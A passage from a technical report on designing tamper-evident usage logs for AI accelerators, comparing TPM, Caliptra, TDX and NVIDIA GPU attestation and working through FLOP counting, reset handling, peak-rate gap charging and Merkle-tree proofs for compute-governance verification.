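The verifier compares these values with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release. IETF gives the example identifier NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, for a driver version for the GH100 GPU. A separate file covers the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU card. Intel describes an arrangement in which NVIDIA's online service checks the GPU and Intel's service checks the TDX virtual machine that uses it.

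NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists results that a verifier can report after this comparison, including the GPU model, a unique identifier, the nonce, whether secure boot is on, the debugging status, and whether the driver and VBIOS versions match their reference files. The identifier would help a verifier match a report to an inventory of chips, but none of these results shows how long or how heavily the GPU has been used.

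The word "driver" can also mislead. In a forum question, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that a GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver on the server. The answer said that the GPU's measurements cover its VBIOS and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The server's own measurements would have to cover the rest of the driver. If a modified driver on the server counted the GPU's work, the count could be false even though the GPU's report showed no problem. This is one user's test, but it is consistent with the separation between the GPU's measurements and the virtual machine's.

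A hardware repair can also change the measurements. NVIDIA warned that Hopper GPUs might fail attestation after diagnostics permanently disabled a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognize the changed measurement as legitimate. The new measurement permanently reflects an event in the GPU's past, but that event is a repair rather than computation.

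NVIDIA's documents do not describe a GPU measurement that accumulates like a PCR. Measurements with published reference values are also unlikely to include a hidden usage total, because they should be the same on every GPU with the same firmware and settings, and a usage total would vary with how long each GPU had worked. A GPU could report a total in an entry with no reference value, but these documents mention no such entry.

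The descriptions of GPU measurements are also less detailed than an outside verifier might want. For the ConnectX-8 network chip, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains the measurements index by index. For example, index 1 holds the firmware version and index 2 holds a hash of a particular piece of firmware. The GPU reference files instead use generic names such as "Measurement_1". A customer can still check whether a value matches, but a regulator would learn little from these names about what a GPU records.

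NVIDIA does use TPMs elsewhere in its AI systems. The switch tray, which connects GPUs in a rack, has a TPM that signs quotes covering the operating system's boot loaders and some firmware settings, according to NVIDIA. Separate security components report the firmware measurements through SPDM. The racks that hold the GPUs therefore already use the hash-register pattern, but it records how the switch started, not what the GPUs computed.

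### The three designs compared

| | Caliptra | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the register sits | Inside the chip it measures | In the protected state of each virtual machine | Signed measurements come from the GPU, but no extendable register is described |
| What resets it | A cold boot; firmware can also clear unlocked PCRs | The end of the virtual machine | Not described |
| Whether a reset leaves a trace | Reset counters come with the quote, but its signed hash does not cover them | No count of earlier virtual machines | Not described |
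| Where the log is kept | Outside Caliptra, apart from a temporary boot log | In the virtual machine's memory | No log described; the report lists each measurement |
| Whether it measures usage | Not AI computation; version 2 counts uses of some encryption keys | Only if software in the virtual machine records it | No such measurement described |

Caliptra comes closest to what a usage log would need, because its registers could sit on the same silicon as the computing units and it has unused PCRs. It would still need a circuit to count the work and a signed record that survives a power cycle. TDX could protect a usage log from the host during the lifetime of one virtual machine, but its registers are in the server's processor, while most AI computation takes place on the accelerators. NVIDIA's GPUs do much of that computation, but the public documents do not establish whether any of their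 registers could hold such a log.

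## A usage log for AI chips built on the same pattern

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that would keep a trustworthy count of their own computation. A hash register like the TPM's could, with little modification, protect the count from later changes. Handling restarts would take more thought, because a usage log has to cover months. A false count is also harder to spot than a false boot measurement.

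### What the proposals require

In *Part II* of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI accelerator and sits in a tamper-protected enclosure. They propose two kinds of record.

In transparent logging, the hardware takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores only their hashes. At an audit, the developer supplies snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data needed to show how the memory changed between them. This is fairly simple to build, but the auditor sees confidential material. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the full record on site unless an incident requires its release, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing it after a delay.

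The other record counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of AI computation, and attributes them to a model rather than to a chip. Each time an accelerator powers on, it gets a new session number and a counter set to zero. When it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches a list of every session that contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the same design, calls these lists receipts.

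The receiver merges the sender's list of counts with its own and keeps the higher count for each session. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single tally, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each session takes 28 bytes, so the list for a cluster of a million accelerators would need about 30 megabytes.

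An owner could try to evade the count by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose logging a hash of all outside data and requiring either an auditor's explanation of the data or proof that it is several months old. If each workload could use 10^26 operations and the delay were three months, reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months.

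The scheme assumes that the hardware can keep an accurate count for its own accelerator, whether from performance counters, the code it executes or its power use. It therefore depends on a measuring agent that somebody still has to build.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) outline that agent in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Meters on the chip would record clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the chip would sign the readings with its own key. The verifier would get the public key before the measurements began. They list tampering with the meters and splitting work among several data centres among the possible attacks. They also point out that the readings could be selective unless the verifier knew which chips took part in a training run.

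*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms and classes on-chip metering as plausible but without a working prototype. NVIDIA's H100 GPUs already have FLOP counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for wide deployment.

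Ansari also argues that such hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. A state with a specialist laboratory could alter a single chip's circuits, but altering thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The hardware therefore needs to ensure that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records. Petrie and Aarne agree that this is enough for checking past use. A chip that must guarantee its future behaviour would also have to disable itself when attacked.

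### Trials and legal requirements by late 2026

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the closest published trial, which measured a chip from outside. A probe on the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, meaning answering queries and idling. The detector still flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

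The trial used one GPU and a small model, and the simulated cheater did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The results also depended on trustworthy reference recordings. When the recordings left out idling, the detector raised false alarms almost constantly while the GPU was idle, so a verifier would notice the fault. But when they included secret training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. Keylime's reference lists have the same weakness if an operator creates them on an infected computer.

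Kimpson's detector identifies the kind of work, but a usage log must also record the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power alone is a poor guide to the amount, because the energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. On A100 GPUs, the paper's worst-case calculation could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to evade the power meter hid at least 0.41 of capacity.

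They also wrote that chips do not yet have tamper-resistant ways to read out their usage counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses timed puzzles that the GPU must solve instead of trusted hardware, but these show whether a GPU is busy, not how many operations it has done.

NVIDIA already collects some usage data through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that was optional at launch. The service's software runs on the customer's server, and NVIDIA lists power, clock speeds and utilisation among its readings. In November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the service, which covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement is meant to verify the chips' identity and location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence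 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that, on NVIDIA's two newest chip generations, the service also checks that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. This check would not necessarily expose an owner who altered the monitoring software to report lower utilisation.

The American measures of late 2026 also concerned location and access rather than metered use. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify "whether the product has been illegally diverted", according to the bill text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

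A Commerce Department rule from November requires a licence for chips going to data centres that give certain foreign companies access to more than a set amount of computing capacity. Exporters have to keep records of the data centres' customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because the threshold is based on the chips' capacity, nobody has to meter their use. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a US congressman, planned to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

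Some laws already depend on usage figures. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to Ansari, however, regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### One design worked through

Suppose an AI chip has a counting circuit and a hash register on the same piece of silicon, and any reset of the register also stops the computing units. At the end of each interval, the circuit writes a 100-byte entry, hashes the whole entry and extends the register with the digest. The entry itself goes to ordinary memory outside the chip.

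| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Format version and entry type | 4 |
| Chip identifier | 16 |
| Boot count | 8 |
| Sequence number | 8 |
| Start of the interval | 8 |
| Length of the interval | 8 |
| Operations in the interval, counted separately for four number formats | 32 |
| Running total since manufacture | 16 |

The separate counts are necessary because operations in different formats are not equivalent. Kimpson and colleagues give the A100's peak as 19.5 trillion operations a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. The running total needs more than eight bytes because an eight-byte counter can only reach about 1.8 × 10^19, which a chip doing 10^15 operations a second would exceed in about five hours.

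The circuit counts the operations the chip executes, which can differ from the number a developer would report because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run reported as 10^25 operations in which the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. A rule that limits computation would have to specify which count it applies to.

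The length of the interval determines the size of the log:

| One entry every | Entries per chip per year | Log per chip per year | Log for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 31.5 million | 3.15 GB | 31.5 TB |
| Minute | 525,600 | 52.6 MB | 526 GB |
| Hour | 8,760 | 0.88 MB | 8.8 GB |

Even a slow register could keep up with the log, because at 5.43 milliseconds per extend, the 2004 figure for a TPM, it could record about 184 entries a second. The exception would be a TPM that several chips in a server shared over an encrypted connection. One developer measured 140 milliseconds for such an extend, so eight chips that each logged one entry a second would need 1.12 seconds of TPM time every second.

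Checking the log would not be a serious burden either. If each chip logged one entry a second, 10,000 chips would produce 864 million entries a day. The verifier would compute two hashes for each, one for the entry and one for the extend. A single processor core computing a million hashes a second would check a day's entries in about half an hour.

The choice of interval therefore depends more on what the verifier should see. Entries a second apart could be compared with a power trace, which Kimpson analysed in five-second windows. They would also show when a company started a training run, when the run failed and how long the repair took. Hourly entries would reveal much less of this, but the verifier would not be able to pick out a burst of training lasting a few minutes.

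Once the log matches the register, the verifier can check that the sequence numbers have no gaps, that each interval starts where the last one ended and that the running total adds up. It can also reject any count higher than the chip could reach, which is 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour for a chip with a peak of 10^15 a second. These checks would expose a broken counter or a clumsy forgery, but a counter that consistently recorded a tenth of the true figure would pass them all.

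### The price of a lost epoch

Suppose first that nothing on the chip survives a reset except the boot count, and that the verifier requests one quote a day. The owner runs the chip at full speed from one quote until just before the next, then resets it and deletes the log. The next quote shows that a reset took place, but no evidence remains of the work. The most that one reset can hide is

10^15 operations per second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

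If the owner did this with all 10,000 chips in a cluster, the hidden work could reach 8.64 × 10^23 operations in a day. Twelve days of this would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

With hourly quotes, one reset could hide at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations per chip. The owner could still hide a full day's work by resetting the chip 24 times, but that many resets would be much harder to explain than one.

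### Charging gaps at the peak rate

The verifier can remove most of the benefit of hiding work by assuming that the chip ran at its peak rate during any period without verified entries. It multiplies that rate by the length of the gap and adds the result to the owner's total. It should time the gap by its own clock, because the owner may be able to influence the chip's. An owner who hides a day's work then gets a total at least as high as a complete log would have given.

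*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes similar accounting for whole data centres. The owner adds up the declared computation that the verifier has confirmed and compares the total with what the chips could have done in the same period. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden training run, the owner has shown that none took place. The example cluster could do 2.59 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, so its owner would have to account for at least 61% of that capacity to show that fewer than 10^25 operations were left over. A log with verified idle periods would let the owner count idle time towards that 61%.

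The verifier has to assume that the chip ran at the peak rate for its fastest number format during the gap, even if the owner normally uses a slower format. On an A100, 8-bit integer operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the verifier assumed the 16-bit rate, an owner who used 8-bit arithmetic during the gap could hide half of the work.

The rule also limits only the amount of computation. If an owner runs the chips at 90% of their peak, keeping a day's work secret would add about 11% to the computation counted against its allowance for that day. The owner might accept this if an agreement banned a particular kind of training and it had plenty of its allowance left. The verifier would therefore need a limit on the number of gaps, or a right to inspect the site after one.

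Honest owners' logs will have gaps too, because chips crash. Suppose the chips in the example cluster run at 40% of their peak on average, and each crashes once every 100 days, which makes 100 crashes a day across the cluster. If crashes occur at random times and the chips restart at once, each crash destroys an average of 12 hours of unverified log. Those 12 hours are counted at peak, as 4.32 × 10^19 operations, although the chip did only 1.73 × 10^19. Across the cluster, the overcount is about 0.75% of the work done, which most owners could tolerate.

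A power failure that stops all 10,000 chips just before the daily quote has a much larger effect. The owner is counted as having run every chip at peak for a full day, which overstates the work done by a day and a half of the cluster's normal work. If the fastest format has twice the peak rate assumed here, the overstatement rises to four days' work.

The owner can reduce these charges by having each chip sign its register value every ten minutes and storing the signed value elsewhere with the log. These checkpoints don't need a fresh nonce from the verifier, because a nonce shows that evidence is recent, and a checkpoint only has to show what the register held at some point in a particular epoch. The boot count and sequence number in the last entry establish that. Withholding later checkpoints would only lengthen the gap and increase the charge. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the owner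 would be charged for about 15 minutes of normal work after the power failure, plus the time until the chips restarted.

That last charge could become the largest. A chip that spent 30 days without power in a repair shop would be charged for 2.59 × 10^21 operations it never performed, unless the owner could prove where it had been.

### A total that survives the reset

Usage figures have an advantage over boot measurements because a chip can add them up. If the owner loses a usage log, a surviving total still shows how much work the missing entries covered, whereas the surviving hash of a lost boot log shows only that something is missing.

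The chip could save its exact total in non-volatile memory at the start of every hour and again during an orderly shutdown. After a sudden loss of power, it would add 3.6 × 10^18 operations, the most it could have done in an hour, to the last saved total. A TPM's hybrid counter jumps ahead in the same way after a power cut. With only one save an hour, the memory would also last for decades.

The chip thus applies the peak-rate rule to itself, but only for the hour in which it lost power. An owner who cut the power every 59 minutes would gain nothing. The chip in the repair shop would be assigned at most one hour of peak use instead of 30 days. In the example cluster, with 100 crashes a day, the overcount would fall from 0.75% to less than 0.1%.

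The verifier would still lose the details of the missing period, such as when the chip was busy and which number formats it used. It would also still need the peak-rate rule for a chip that never came back, because otherwise an owner could run a chip hard for a month, report it destroyed and hide its last total from the verifier.

### Which parts of the TPM design carry over

| Part | Transfer to a usage log |
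|---|---|
| Folding entries into a register | Carries over |
| Quotes | Carry over, but the signature should also cover the boot count and the running total |
| Prefix checks | Carry over within an epoch |
| Resets | Need changing, so that a total and a boot count survive |
| Log storage | Needs changing, so that the verifier has its own copy |
| Failure handling | Needs changing, because the chip can compute without a working register |
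| Reference values | Do not carry over |
| Caching | Does not carry over |

The parts that carry over also scale well. For prefix checks, the verifier has to store 40 bytes per chip, or 400 kilobytes for the whole cluster. Each chip has its own chain, so the registers do not establish the order of events on different chips. If the order mattered, each rack could have a separate register that is extended every hour with the register values of all its chips.

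A usage log can use the same hashing as measured boot, but it cannot follow the rule of measuring before execution. Firmware measures a program before starting it, so the program cannot interfere with its own measurement. A chip's operations can be counted only after they are done, so software must be unable to alter the counting circuit at any point in the interval, not just at the moment of the extend.

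The verifier could collect the new log entries with each quote instead of relying on the owner's copy. At one entry a second, it would receive 8.64 megabytes per chip per day.

A PC keeps running when its TPM is in failure mode, but an AI chip could stop computing when it could not extend its register. This would prevent unrecorded work, but a fault in a small circuit would then disable an expensive chip in the middle of a training run. The alternative is to let the chip continue and assume it ran at its peak rate during the unrecorded time. That would be enough to enforce a limit on total computation, but not a ban on a particular kind of work.

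A usage log has no equivalent of the reference values in measured boot, because nobody can know in advance how many operations a chip should perform in a given period. A false figure therefore looks like any other entry, and the verifier has to compare the log with outside evidence, such as power measurements or the results of rerunning part of the declared work.

IMA skips files it has already measured, but a usage log that skipped repeated entries in this way would make the usage total too low. A usage log can save space more safely by covering a longer interval with one entry. If a chip stood idle for a weekend, a single 48-hour entry with a count of zero could replace 172,800 one-second entries without losing any information.

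### Proving one entry without revealing the rest

An owner might agree to show a regulator the log for one disputed hour but not the rest of the year. A linear chain like the TPM's makes this awkward. To prove that an entry is in the chain, the owner has to supply the register value from just before it and the digests of all later entries, so that the verifier can recompute the final value.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes differently. For four entries a, b, c and d, the chip first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pairs together:

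root = H( H(H(a) || H(b)) || H(H(c) || H(d)) )

The chip signs the root. To prove that c is in the log, the owner reveals c, the hash of d and the combined hash of a and b. The verifier computes the root from these three values and compares it with the signed one. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof.

| | Linear chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the year's first entry, with one entry an hour | 280 KB | 448 bytes |
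| The same, with one entry a second | 1 GB | 800 bytes |
| What the chip has to keep | One hash | Up to 25 hashes |

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes logging AI agents' decisions in either a linear chain or a Merkle tree, and cites certificate transparency, the public logs of website certificates, as an established precedent. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to commit to the list of documents in a training set and a linear chain to record the training itself. The chain's long proofs are not a disadvantage in this design because an auditor recomputes the entire chain.

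With either structure, hashing alone may not keep an entry secret. Most fields in a usage entry are predictable, so a verifier could guess that a chip had been idle at a certain hour, hash the corresponding entry and compare the result with the digest. To prevent this, the chip could add 16 random bytes to each entry before hashing it, and the owner would reveal those bytes only with the entry.

Short proofs also limit what the verifier can check. A verifier with the whole log can add up the counts, but one who sees only the latest entry has to trust the chip's running total. To spot-check that total, the verifier could choose a few entries at random and require the owner to reveal each one along with the entry before it. The difference between their running totals should equal the later entry's count. The verifier has to choose the entries because a proof shows that an entry is in the log,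 but not that it is typical.

The chip could also combine the two structures by building a tree from each day's entries and extending an ordinary register with the tree's root. A proof for any second of the year would then need at most about 12 kilobytes, and the register would work exactly like a PCR. The chip would have to sign the unfinished tree when asked for a quote during the day, since the register would not yet cover the latest entries.

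### Whether the precedent encourages or misleads

Measured boot is an encouraging precedent for the designer of a usage log. TPMs from 2004 were already fast enough to record one entry a second, and the log needs little storage. The faults in deployed machines, such as register banks that the firmware left empty and reset lines that software could drive, are now well documented, so a new chip can avoid them. A usage log is also simpler than a boot log in some ways. A single circuit writes every entry in the same format, whereas the motherboard maker's firmware, the boot loader and the operating system all write to a PC's boot log.

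But all of this helps protect a count that nobody can yet produce reliably. TPMs also took a long time to reach their present state, and researchers were still finding new ways to reset them in 2024, two decades after the first version of IMA. A new meter would probably have faults too, and attackers would have more to gain from exploiting them.

A sceptic could argue that the precedent is misleading. Measured boot works best when the owner wants an honest result and the verifier knows which digests to expect. A usage log would have neither advantage. A valid signature might make a false count more persuasive than an unsigned report, because people would mistake strong cryptography for an accurate count.

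The sceptic is right about the signature, but a signed log also commits the owner to specific figures that other evidence can contradict. Kimpson and colleagues found that a verifier with the most favourable additional powers, including the ability to rerun declared work under observed conditions, could limit the work hidden from a power trace to 5.9% of capacity. If that fraction applied to the example cluster, its owner would need more than six months to hide 10^25 operations. Obtaining the power trace would take effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that precise measurements might require a device between each chip and its power supply, in a tamper-evident container.

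The owner would also have to physically tamper with the counters on more chips to hide more work. To hide half of the cluster's work, the owner would have to alter about 5,000 of the 10,000 chips. An inspector who could recognise an altered chip and examined ten at random would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding none. If the owner altered just 100 chips, an inspector who sampled 300 would find none about 5% of the time, but those 100 chips could hide only 1% of the cluster's capacity. These odds would not apply to a flaw in the meter's firmware, because an owner who found one could use it on every chip without leaving a mark.
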